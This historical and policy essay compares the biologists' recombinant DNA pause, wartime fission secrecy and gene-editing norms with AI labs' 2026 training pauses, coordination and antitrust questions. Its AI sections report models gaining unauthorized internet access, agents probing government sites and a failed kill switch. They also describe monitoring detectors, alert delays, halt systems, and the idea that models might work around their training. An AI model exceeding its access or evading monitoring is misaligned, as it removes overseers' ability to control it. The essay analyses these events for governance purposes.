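In June 1976 the NIH turned this scheme into detailed guidelines. Physical containment ran from P1, a standard laboratory, to P4, a maximum-security one. Biological containment ran from EK1, an ordinary laboratory strain of *E. coli*, to EK3, a disabled strain that had also passed tests in animals or people. Stricter containment of one kind sometimes allowed looser containment of the other. Cloning random pieces of monkey or human DNA, for example, required either P4 with an EK2 strain or P3 with an EK3 strain.

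The EK2 standard required that no more than one cell in 100 million be able to keep the inserted DNA going in conditions meant to resemble nature. A litre of dense culture holds about a trillion bacteria, so as many as 10,000 of them could still pass on the DNA after a spill. The disabled strain therefore reduced the danger but did not replace physical containment.

Building such a strain was also harder than the scientists at Asilomar had expected. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, needed more than a year to produce one that the NIH would certify. Some experiments that the conference had approved in principle had to wait for this safeguard.

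The NIH enforced the guidelines by making them a condition of its grants, so a university that ignored them could lose its funding. They did not bind private companies, though according to Grace, others followed them voluntarily.

The NIH then relaxed the guidelines in stages as evidence came in. In the late 1970s Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, two NIH scientists, put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice in a maximum-security laboratory. The virus infected mice easily, but the bacteria carrying its DNA almost never did. By the early 1980s most routine experiments needed no special containment, and by 2015 the guidelines placed few constraints on this kind of research.

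The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which the NIH had set up in October 1974 at the request of Berg's group, outlasted the dispute that produced it. It drafted the guidelines, ruled on exceptions and advised on each relaxation. As that work shrank, the committee took up gene therapy, and it reviewed the first approved trial before the trial began in 1990. The Food and Drug Administration also had to clear such trials, and in 1997 the NIH ended the committee's power to approve them. In 2019 the NIH ended the committee's review of individual trials, renamed it and broadened its brief to emerging biotechnology.

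### Why the biologists kept to the pause

Grace found that all scientists followed the moratorium, even though some disagreed with it. Nobody inspected laboratories, so a secret violation is possible. But scientists had little reason to commit one, since they did these experiments to publish them, and publishing would have revealed the violation.

The field was small enough that its leaders knew most of the people who could do the work. Public money paid for nearly all of it, and Fredrickson notes that NIH grants supported some European laboratories too. The pause lasted seven months, and researchers had plenty of other experiments to do in the meantime.

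Fear of the law probably mattered less at this stage than people sometimes suggest. It helps explain the agreement at Asilomar, where lawyers gave their warnings just before the vote, and why universities later followed the guidelines so carefully. But scientists had already kept the moratorium for months before Asilomar. Politicians got involved despite the scientists' restraint. Fredrickson, who issued the guidelines as director of the NIH, describes about five years of hearings, draft bills and attempts to stop the research in court. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, appointed a citizens' board to review the research, but Congress never passed a law on the subject.

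Compliance weakened when commercial competition arrived. In early 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing a Harvard group to clone the gene for insulin, which had obvious commercial value. The team used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. It later destroyed the material and repeated the work with a certified one, and the public learned of the breach only months afterwards. One case can't prove that competition caused the lapse, but following the rule would have meant only a short wait, and it's hard to see why the team would have broken it without a rival.

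### Whether the biologists overestimated the danger

Watson, Cohen and Boyer later criticised the episode, and subsequent evidence mostly supports them on the size of the risk. Nobody has traced an outbreak of disease to the experiments that Berg's group wanted deferred. Biologists learned that genes often move between species in nature, so the new combinations were less unusual than they had seemed. A bacterium carrying foreign genes also tends to grow poorly, because it spends energy on genes that don't help it. Bernard Davis, a Harvard bacteriologist, argued that such organisms posed no risk to the public because natural selection would favour ordinary ones.

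Defenders of the pause reply that nobody could have known this in 1974. They are right about the most important evidence, since scientists did not yet know how often genes moved between species, and Rowe and Martin had not done their experiment. A pause also shouldn't be judged only by how things turned out, just as insuring a house can be sensible even if it never burns down.

But biologists could have known some of this already. They had worked with mutant bacteria, which were usually feeble, and specialists in infectious disease could have told them more about what a germ needs to spread. The shortage of such specialists at Asilomar probably made the uncertainty look larger than it was. Pausing for seven months to find out was reasonable. The stricter rules of 1976 are harder to defend because they slowed useful research for several years, though the NIH needed evidence before it could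 relax them.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's first pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face in July. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research computers, have testers attack them, and monitor more of its training. The pause did not cover pretraining, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller-scale training and evaluations were continuing.

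The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold with no announced end date. Many jobs involving Astra, the model that OpenAI suspected of being Critical for cybersecurity, also stayed on hold until engineers could move them to more secure systems. The engineers moved safety research first.

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. The company was under considerable commercial pressure. *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) reported that some investors were already disappointed with its growth, and that its operating loss had risen from $9.3 billion in the first quarter to $12.3 billion in the second. Sam Altman, the chief executive, still expected to release new models soon and said the pause would affect later ones.

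Anthropic's position that month is harder to follow. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Anthropic said four days before OpenAI's announcement that it would not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its own risk report. On 2 September, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had just disclosed a pause of several weeks in training unreleased models, following incidents in late July. The pause may well have been under way when Anthropic made its earlier statement. Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April, and had blocked most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

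OpenAI paused work again in September, after a research model gained limited internet access. It later said that the pause ran from 20 September to 1 October and covered both training and evaluation of its most capable models, making it broader than the August pause but slightly shorter. Outsiders did not learn of it immediately. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported on 26 September that OpenAI had decided to halt only hours after disclosing other incidents on the 25th. The dates may differ because OpenAI stopped different work on different days, but the public had no way to verify even the start date.

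On 30 November Anthropic announced that it was delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes it as one of several voluntary steps towards rules he would like to see in law, though he still thinks that stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the main passage.

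Amodei called six weeks very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company led by three months, six weeks would use up almost half of its lead. It may lose less than that, since it can use the chips and researchers for other work while pretraining is postponed. Even so, Anthropic gave up time at the start of a new model, whereas the biologists lost no market by pausing.

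### What had to be true before training resumed

OpenAI had set one condition long before it needed it. The OpenAI Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires the company to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Setting a capability threshold early is useful because the people who choose it don't yet have a particular model they want to finish. OpenAI also acted before its final judgment on 1 September. After determining on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools, and by 18 August it required its strictest security for all work involving Astra.

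The condition for ending the halt is weaker than the condition for starting it. The explicit instruction to halt ends once the company has specified safeguards, which it can do before building them. Elsewhere the framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, so OpenAI could not properly have restarted on a plan alone. The biologists also approved experiments that depended on a bacterium nobody had yet made, but the NIH would not let those experiments begin until it had certified the strain. Axios also reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, so the company could change the threshold while working under it.

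A threshold defines when a company should stop but gives little guidance on when it can safely continue. A safety case can fill that gap because it is an argument that the risk is acceptable with the new safeguards in place. On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI published what it called initial guidelines for safety cases in frontier training, while it was still working on a full framework. The guidelines covered technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and the investigation of incidents in which models misbehaved. OpenAI resumed training three days later, so completing the framework was almost certainly not a condition for resuming.

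Before resuming, OpenAI strengthened its monitoring, among other safeguards. Small detectors examine a model's internal activity as it produces each word or part of a word. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated systems, which review what the model did and any reasoning it wrote down. OpenAI estimated that this adds about 20 percent to the computing used by the monitored models as they run. If the monitored part accounts for 60 percent of a training run's computing, the whole run uses about 12 percent more computing.

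That is a large recurring expense, and a company under pressure will be tempted to cut it. But it pays only for detection. Under the August rules, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting concerning activity. Staff then had 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so a model could have kept working for up to an hour after the system detected the activity.

Stopping the job could also fail. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the existing kill switch had not worked in the September incident. According to OpenAI's *Safety* page, the company introduced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, on 9 November. Nine days later OpenAI described its central halt system, with the 35-second limit. The limit starts only when the order to stop is given, and that may take much longer because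 someone has to notice the problem and decide what to do. However, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that its model has reached the internet.

These measures resemble the biologists' two types of containment. Cutting off internet access is like working in a sealed room, and training a model to behave well is a little like using a bacterium that can't survive outside the lab. But Curtiss could grow billions of bacteria and count how many survived, whereas nobody can count how often a model would misbehave in situations its developers haven't tried. A model might also look for ways around its training, which the disabled bacteria never did.

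In all of these pauses, the companies judged for themselves whether they had met their conditions, and the conditions were vague. Condon quoted OpenAI's September promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. Anthropic's November delay was meant to bring its alignment and security up to a higher standard. Outsiders would need to see that standard in detail to tell whether a model had met it.

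Outside groups took part, but not in the decision to resume. Nolan reported that METR would review the incidents at both companies and that OpenAI had also brought in Redwood Research, a safety group. Reviewing an incident to find what went wrong is different from deciding that the repair is good enough. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the start of work by four outside organisations on 16 November, more than six weeks after OpenAI resumed training.

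This secrecy produces two opposite suspicions. Readers quoted by 刘 asked what evidence could show outsiders that the new protections were adequate. Others wondered whether laboratories would start using safety as an excuse for training runs that had gone badly. Nobody outside the company could easily have told a safety pause from a failed run. The biologists avoided most of this problem by announcing their pause at the start, publishing the reasons, and ending it with rules that any scientist could read.

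### Designing a pause

A pause needs a scope, a trigger, a length, a test for restarting and someone to judge whether it has been met, and each of these can go wrong in more than one way.

If a pause is too narrow, the danger may lie in work it doesn't cover. Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the reinforcement learning runs and internal uses it considered riskiest, and did not monitor every training run in which models used tools. A pause that is too broad can stop the research needed to end it. Berg's group had asked scientists to defer putting tumour virus DNA into bacteria. Rowe and Martin later did this, and their experiment did the most to show that the danger was small. A permanent ban would have prevented it. A sensible pause therefore exempts safety research under strict conditions, with checks that the exemption doesn't expand to cover ordinary development.

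The choice of trigger determines how early the pause comes. An incident is hard to ignore, but by then the harm may already have happened. "Roon", a well-known anonymous commentator quoted by Nolan, welcomed the summer pauses but hoped that next time the companies would act before anything went wrong. A capability threshold can trigger a pause earlier, provided that the tests keep up with the models and the company accepts the results. Anthropic's November delay needed neither an incident nor a threshold. It was the most cautious of the 2026 pauses, but it is also the easiest to skip next time because nothing required it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just ad hoc decisions.

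A pause of fixed length is simple to announce and check, but people can wait it out without solving anything. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member quoted by Axios, argued that the aim should be enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, not a set delay. In an open-ended pause, however, participants may lose patience or disagree about whether it is over. A short pause can also become a long one, as when influenza researchers began a 60-day pause on some H5N1 bird flu experiments in 2012 and resumed about a year later. Berg's group found a good compromise by setting a condition for ending the pause and calling a meeting at which scientists would have to discuss it.

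A company should set its conditions for resuming before it pauses, or at least before anyone knows the results. Otherwise it can look at what it has managed to fix and decide that this was all it needed. The conditions should be specific things that someone can check. Requiring management to be confident is too weak, because a determined management can always become confident, while nobody could prove that a model will never misbehave, so a company would eventually ignore that requirement. For example, OpenAI could have promised not to resume until its stop system had worked in 100 surprise drills and outside testers had spent two weeks trying and failing to reach the internet from a training computer. Failing either test would have given a clear reason to wait, although passing both would not have shown that the models were safe.

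A test for resuming work helps little if the people judging the results badly want it to be passed. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that the length of these efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for companies to verify alignment internally. The biologists who voted at Asilomar were not neutral either, since they wanted to get back to work, and critics later objected that they had settled a public question among themselves. But the final decision passed to the NIH, which had no product to sell and could withhold money from anyone who broke the rules. The NIH's independence was limited, though, because it existed partly to promote the research it was restricting. The AI companies had no equivalent judge in 2026. Their embedded evaluators could become one if they are in place before the next pause and their approval is a condition of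 restarting.

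## Getting rival groups to hold back together

A lab that pauses alone gives its rivals time to catch up, so people who want to slow down usually want their competitors to slow down too. That takes an agreement among groups that may not trust one another. Physicists tried to reach such an agreement about uranium research in 1939 and failed, but many of the same people succeeded in 1940.

### Szilard's letter and the telegram to Paris

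Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began thinking about nuclear chain reactions in 1933. In a chain reaction, a neutron makes a nucleus release more neutrons, which do the same to other nuclei. Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) reconstructs from letters and interviews how Szilard responded to the danger. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share their dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought his chain reaction couldn't work, which was true of the versions he then had in mind, and they suspected him of wanting money because he had patented it.

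By January 1939 scientists had discovered fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus. A chain reaction was possible only if each fission released enough new neutrons. Szilard, by then in New York, urged secrecy on Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. Fermi replied "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the danger was real and taking precautions.

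On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was working on fission. He mentioned extremely dangerous bombs, but said he was writing only to explain a cable he might send some weeks later. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, telling him that Columbia was studying fission but not mentioning secrecy. No cable came, so the French assumed that Szilard had given up the idea, and in March they published their finding that fission does release neutrons.

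Fermi and Szilard had just found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, on 16 March, the day after German troops occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and Edward Teller pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi believed that publication was basic to scientific morality, but after a long argument he said that this was a democracy and he would accept the majority's wish. He asked the journal to wait. When the French paper arrived, Fermi thought there was no secret left. Szilard answered that nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission released, which was the crucial number. They asked George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, to decide whether to publish, and he took his time.

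On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf telegraphed a plan to Hans Halban, a member of Joliot's team whom he knew well. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would not print them until the danger had passed. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan. Niels Bohr doubted that secrecy would work but went along with it, and a competing group in Washington promised to withhold future results.

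The French refused, for several reasons. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy. His team expected nuclear power long before a bomb, and feared losing the money to develop it if others published first. They also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded them. Finally, they had seen an American news report that the Washington group had already found neutrons from fission. Szilard cabled to explain that those neutrons were a harmless by-product, released seconds later, but Joliot replied that his opinion was "to publish now".

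On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

### Breit's committee

After war began in September 1939, British, French and German physicists could no longer publish, but Americans still could. Szilard asked a new government committee on uranium to arrange secrecy, and suggested paying young physicists who gave up publications. At one of the committee's meetings in April 1940, an admiral told him that the scientists could censor themselves if they thought it necessary.

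Szilard had already withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor. Then Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for slowing neutrons down in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this quiet, but complied when Pegram asked. Later that year German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never got enough of it. Weart thinks publishing the American result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

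One important result did get out. In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley reported making neptunium from uranium, without noticing that this was the first step towards plutonium, which could fuel a bomb. Asking physicists to use their own discretion could not have prevented the report, because these two did not know their result was sensitive.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had found a better method. He had just joined the National Academy of Sciences and got its research council to appoint a committee on publications. He then asked journal editors to send the committee papers on fission before printing them. The committee circulated each paper by mail, released the harmless ones and held back the rest. Physicists whose papers were withheld could expect eventual publication with the original date and an acknowledgment of their public spirit. Within weeks the physicists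 had closed off American publication on fission without any government involvement.

Several things had changed since 1939. France was falling, so the danger no longer seemed remote. Breit spoke for a national academy, and he needed only American cooperation because the war had already stopped the Europeans from publishing. He could also work through a few editors instead of persuading every laboratory. We can't measure how much each change mattered, since they happened at about the same time. But the war alone was not enough, because Fermi still opposed secrecy after it began and gave way at Pegram's request.

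The physicists restricted publication but not research, and they did it to stay ahead of Germany. Their success is therefore good evidence that allies can keep a secret from an enemy, but weaker evidence that competitors can agree to give up work they want to do. The secrecy also drew attention to the research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American papers on fission had disappeared, and he warned Stalin that the Americans were probably building a bomb.

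### Loke's six cases

Loke looked for other examples during a summer fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, and wrote them up in *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*. Loke gathered 20 leads, spent an hour or two on each, and scored them on three criteria: whether private groups led the effort, whether it concerned technology, and, with half the weight of each of the others, whether it dealt with harm to third parties. Six cases seemed similar enough to AI and had enough documentation. The two most successful were the fission effort and the Asilomar meeting of 1975. The others included attempts to restrict dangerous biology papers and to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

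Such efforts seemed more likely when the risk was easy to see, the government might step in if nobody else acted, the field was small, and well-known scientists and gatekeepers such as journals or large customers gave their support. In synthetic DNA, for example, four companies had 80 percent of the market, and large drug companies pressed them to screen their orders. Governments often turned the resulting rules into official ones, though the American government's DNA guidance was weaker than either of the industry's own standards.

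Loke acknowledges that the scores were subjective, that several cases came from biotechnology, and that looking for distinct episodes could miss industries where restraint had developed gradually. With so few cases, Loke could not tell how much each factor mattered.

Treating the fission effort as one success also hides its most useful comparison, between 1939 and 1940. The field was even smaller in 1939, when, according to Weart, only Paris and Columbia were doing the key neutron experiment, yet the two groups couldn't agree to hold back. A small field makes everyone easier to reach, but it doesn't give rivals a reason to trust each other.

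### He Jiankui and the norm against editing embryos

In December 2015 the American and British science academies and the Chinese Academy of Sciences held a summit in Washington on editing human genes. A change to an embryo's genes can pass to later generations. The organisers' closing statement called it irresponsible to create a pregnancy from an edited embryo until researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate. It also called for proper regulation, but it set up no inspections and named no one to decide when the conditions had been met.

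He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, nevertheless recruited couples in which the father had HIV and edited their embryos to disable CCR5, a gene whose product HIV uses to enter cells. There was little medical need, since doctors could already prevent the father from passing HIV to the child by washing his sperm. Twin girls were born in 2018 and a third child in 2019.

Several scientists abroad knew of the plan or the pregnancy. Matthew Porteus, a gene-editing researcher at Stanford, said he had strongly advised against the plan when He described it early in 2018. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, learned of the pregnancy that April and objected by email, but remained an adviser until the news came out. Neither man alerted the public. They had no obvious place to report it, and He had told Porteus that he had ethical approval, which a Chinese investigation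 later found was forged.

The public learned of the experiment in November 2018, just before the second summit, in Hong Kong, when *MIT Technology Review* reported on documents in a Chinese trial registry. More than 100 Chinese scientists condemned the experiment. David Baltimore, who had helped organise Asilomar and chaired the Hong Kong summit, called it a failure of self-regulation. He Jiankui's university dismissed him. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and fined him 3 million yuan. Two colleagues received shorter sentences.

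The norm probably deterred many people, since few scientists have tried to repeat the experiment. But it provided no way to detect a determined violator or stop one in time. China already had rules against pregnancies from edited embryos, but they carried no serious penalties. In 2021 it made implanting such embryos a specific crime. The prison sentence came after the children were born, though it may deter the next person.

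### The arithmetic of joint restraint

Suppose that *n* groups agree to hold back, and that each keeps its word with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that they all comply is *pⁿ*. If *p* is 0.9, that chance is 0.59 for five groups and 0.12 for twenty.

| Chance that each group complies | Chance that all 5 comply | Chance that all 20 comply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
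| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

Embryo editing is harder to restrain because so many laboratories and clinics can do it. If 500 could, and each independently had a 99.9 percent chance of following the norm against it, the chance that all of them followed it would be only about 61 percent.

These figures matter most when a single breach ruins the agreement, as with a published secret. Some agreements can survive a few breaches. If twenty groups each independently have a 0.9 chance of complying, the chance that no more than two cheat is about 0.68, compared with 0.12 for perfect compliance. A pact to slow AI might survive cheating by two small labs that were well behind, but it might not survive cheating by the leader.

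Monitoring and penalties raise *p*. If a company would gain $1 billion by cheating and lose $5 billion if caught, cheating loses money on average once the chance of detection exceeds 20 percent. A bigger penalty can make up for weak monitoring, but no penalty deters a company that expects never to be caught. The members could enforce penalties together by each depositing money with an independent body and forfeiting it for a serious breach. That body, rather than the members, would have to decide what counted as a breach, because a company that received part of a rival's deposit would have a reason to make accusations.

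A company that makes a conditional promise, to pause only if its rivals do, takes little risk in signing, so more companies may join. Their choices then depend on one another and are likely to hold or fail together, so the multiplication above no longer applies. Alaga and Schuett propose a scheme of this kind in *Coordinated pausing*. When a model fails tests for dangerous abilities, its developer pauses, and other developers pause related work. But conditional promises need monitoring that can show compliance as well as catch cheating. Otherwise a false rumour of cheating can end the agreement, much as a misleading news report helped persuade Joliot to publish.

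Badly chosen conditions can also leave no lab obliged to stop. According to Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026), Anthropic announced in February that it would no longer commit to delaying potentially dangerous work alone if it believed it lacked a significant lead. If every lab adopted that rule and none was far ahead, none would have to wait. Anthropic delayed pretraining in November, which shows that a company can do more than its policy requires, but rivals can't plan around delays that a company hasn't promised.

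### What AI employees and executives asked for

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. They argued that each company and country faced intense pressure not to slow down alone. *Pacing the Frontier* did not yet ask anyone to slow down, as Stan (2026) noted in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* on the day it appeared.

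The request was modest, but the signatures were useful. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and Google's head of AI safety. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement helped create common knowledge, meaning that people know slowing may be necessary and know that their rivals know it too. The French physicists lacked this in 1939, when they didn't know that leading scientists elsewhere had agreed to wait. Common knowledge makes an agreement easier to start, but a company can't learn from it whether its rivals are keeping to the agreement.

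In September Amodei proposed a plan with three steps. Companies would first admit embedded evaluators, who are outside examiners with the same kind of access as employees and could verify the companies' promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei did not insist on that order and expected some steps to be much harder than others.

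Limiting the rate of progress is more flexible than a pause but harder to define, because companies would have to agree on what to measure. A limit on computing power would miss progress from better algorithms, and a limit on test scores would encourage companies to do badly on the tests deliberately. A workable agreement could instead require specific evidence of safety before each large training run, which would slow progress only when the evidence was missing.

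### Competition law

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Courts condemn some outright, such as price-fixing, and judge most others by the rule of reason, weighing their harm to competition against their benefits to it. An agreement to delay better models looks like an agreement to supply customers with less, and safety may not count in its favour. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

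The first lawsuit came within a week of Amodei's essay. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported that four subscribers had sued on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of customers. They argued that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down when the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly supported the essay on the day it appeared, and they also cited the July statement as evidence. They did not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for an exemption. The case gives company lawyers a reason to discourage the detailed talks that a real agreement would need, even though publicly supporting an essay is very different from agreeing on a schedule.

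Amodei had asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not think companies needed an exemption or a new law to start work. Some lawyers agree. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Sharing test methods or warnings about a dangerous flaw is much easier to defend than agreeing to delay a product.

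Senators Schiff and Banks have drafted an exemption that would cover both. Their 2026 bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, would let companies agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI to reduce specified security risks, including loss of human control. The companies would first have to notify the Justice Department of the risk and the scope of the restriction. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of the agreement served another purpose. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the overall risk. A similar House proposal, Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would also require notice to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares responsibility for enforcing antitrust law.

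These conditions are sensible, but both proposals would keep the notices secret, so the public might not know that an agreement existed. The proposals would let companies promise to wait, but neither provides inspectors or a penalty for breaking that promise.

An antitrust exemption faces strong opposition. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. The FTC's chair doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Most of the unnamed antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the contributors,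 so the survey can't show what antitrust experts in general think. Still, guidance on a specific proposal looks like the best first step. Without waiting for Congress, companies could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which it tells them whether it would challenge their plan.

### Chinese labs and downloadable models

An agreement among American companies would leave out the Chinese labs, which are only months behind, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. Suppose they are six months behind and both sides progress at the same speed. If the Americans slow to half speed and the Chinese labs don't, the lead disappears in a year.

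That calculation assumes that the Chinese labs' speed doesn't depend on the Americans', but it partly does, because the Chinese labs train models on the outputs of stronger ones, a practice called distillation. If American companies release stronger models more slowly, the Chinese labs have less to copy. Nobody knows how much this would slow them, and the answer largely determines how long a purely American agreement could last. Anthropic argues that democracies lead mainly because they have more computing power, and that they should avoid making it easier for China to catch up. A longer lead would also leave more time for safety work, which is one reason *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* favours extending it while developing ways to verify agreements between countries that distrust each other.

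But a strategy of staying ahead gives China little reason to trust an offer to slow down together. Breit's committee didn't have this problem because it never needed German cooperation. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that cooperation among democracies can't be enough if the risks are as large as Amodei believes, and proposes a United Nations process on verification. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go further and want the United States and China to lead other countries in limiting dangerous research and the size of training runs. They make verification central because neither side could rely on the other's word. Large training runs are easier to find than embryo editing, since they need many specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Algorithmic research on fewer chips would be much easier to hide.

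When anyone can download a model, any number of people can modify it. Restraint then depends on thousands of users instead of five companies, and there is no hope of getting them all to hold back. An agreement can still delay the next, more capable model if the developers who might publish it take part. For models already in circulation, governments have to rely on defences, such as repairing software flaws before attackers find them.

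### The case against slowing

Delay can do harm even if every competitor takes part. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could eventually prevent 1 percent of those deaths, a six-month delay would lead to around 300,000 deaths that AI could have prevented. But a delay could also make a catastrophe less likely. About 8 billion people are alive, so a delay that lowered the chance of everyone dying by 1 in 1,000 would save 8 million lives on average. A six-month delay would save as many lives as it lost if it lowered that chance by about 1 in 27,000. This calculation ignores future generations and all other benefits and harms, but it suggests that the deaths caused by a short delay are not a decisive reason against it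 if the delay makes AI even slightly safer.

A joint slowdown might not make AI safer. Less careful developers could take the lead, or companies could keep accumulating chips during the delay and then advance in one large jump. Companies might also have nothing useful to do with the time. Amodei thought this about the pause proposed in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had. He now thinks they can learn enough from current models about what can go wrong that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. That is plausible, given how much the companies learned from the incidents of 2026, but it is a reason to slow down only if they spend the time on that research. An agreement should therefore specify the safety work as well as the delay, and should limit the growth of computing power if it lasts long enough for a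 stockpile to matter.

Critics also suspect the companies' motives. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration used that term, meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, for the companies' request for an antitrust exemption. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead gains if everyone slows down and keeps their places. That is a good reason not to let the leading companies write the terms alone, though it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary, and Anthropic would also give up revenue by slowing. An agreement would be easier to trust if its terms were public, if it expired unless an outside body renewed it, and if it put the heaviest restrictions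 on the most capable models, so that smaller competitors could still catch up.

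## Giving outsiders the power to check

A company that promises to slow down also judges whether it has kept its promise, unless outsiders can check. In external review, the decision is examined by people who do not work for the deciders and were not chosen by them alone. Virology, cryptography and banking have all had outside reviewers. In virology they reviewed experiments that had already been done, in cryptography they could only make requests, and in banking they had great power but were often reluctant to use it.

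### The bird flu papers

By late 2011 health authorities had confirmed fewer than 600 human cases of H5N1 bird flu, but more than half of those patients had died. The virus rarely passed between people. That year two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, each made a version that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu might spread in people. The teams wanted to know whether H5N1 could cause a pandemic and which changes in wild viruses should worry health officials. The NIH had helped pay for both studies.

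Fouchier described his results at a conference in September and sent a paper to *Science*, while Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The American government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts on research that people could misuse, to read both. In December the board unanimously advised the authors to publish their general conclusions but withhold the details that would let someone repeat the work. The advice was not binding, but both journals held the papers back while officials looked for a way to give the full versions to scientists who needed them.

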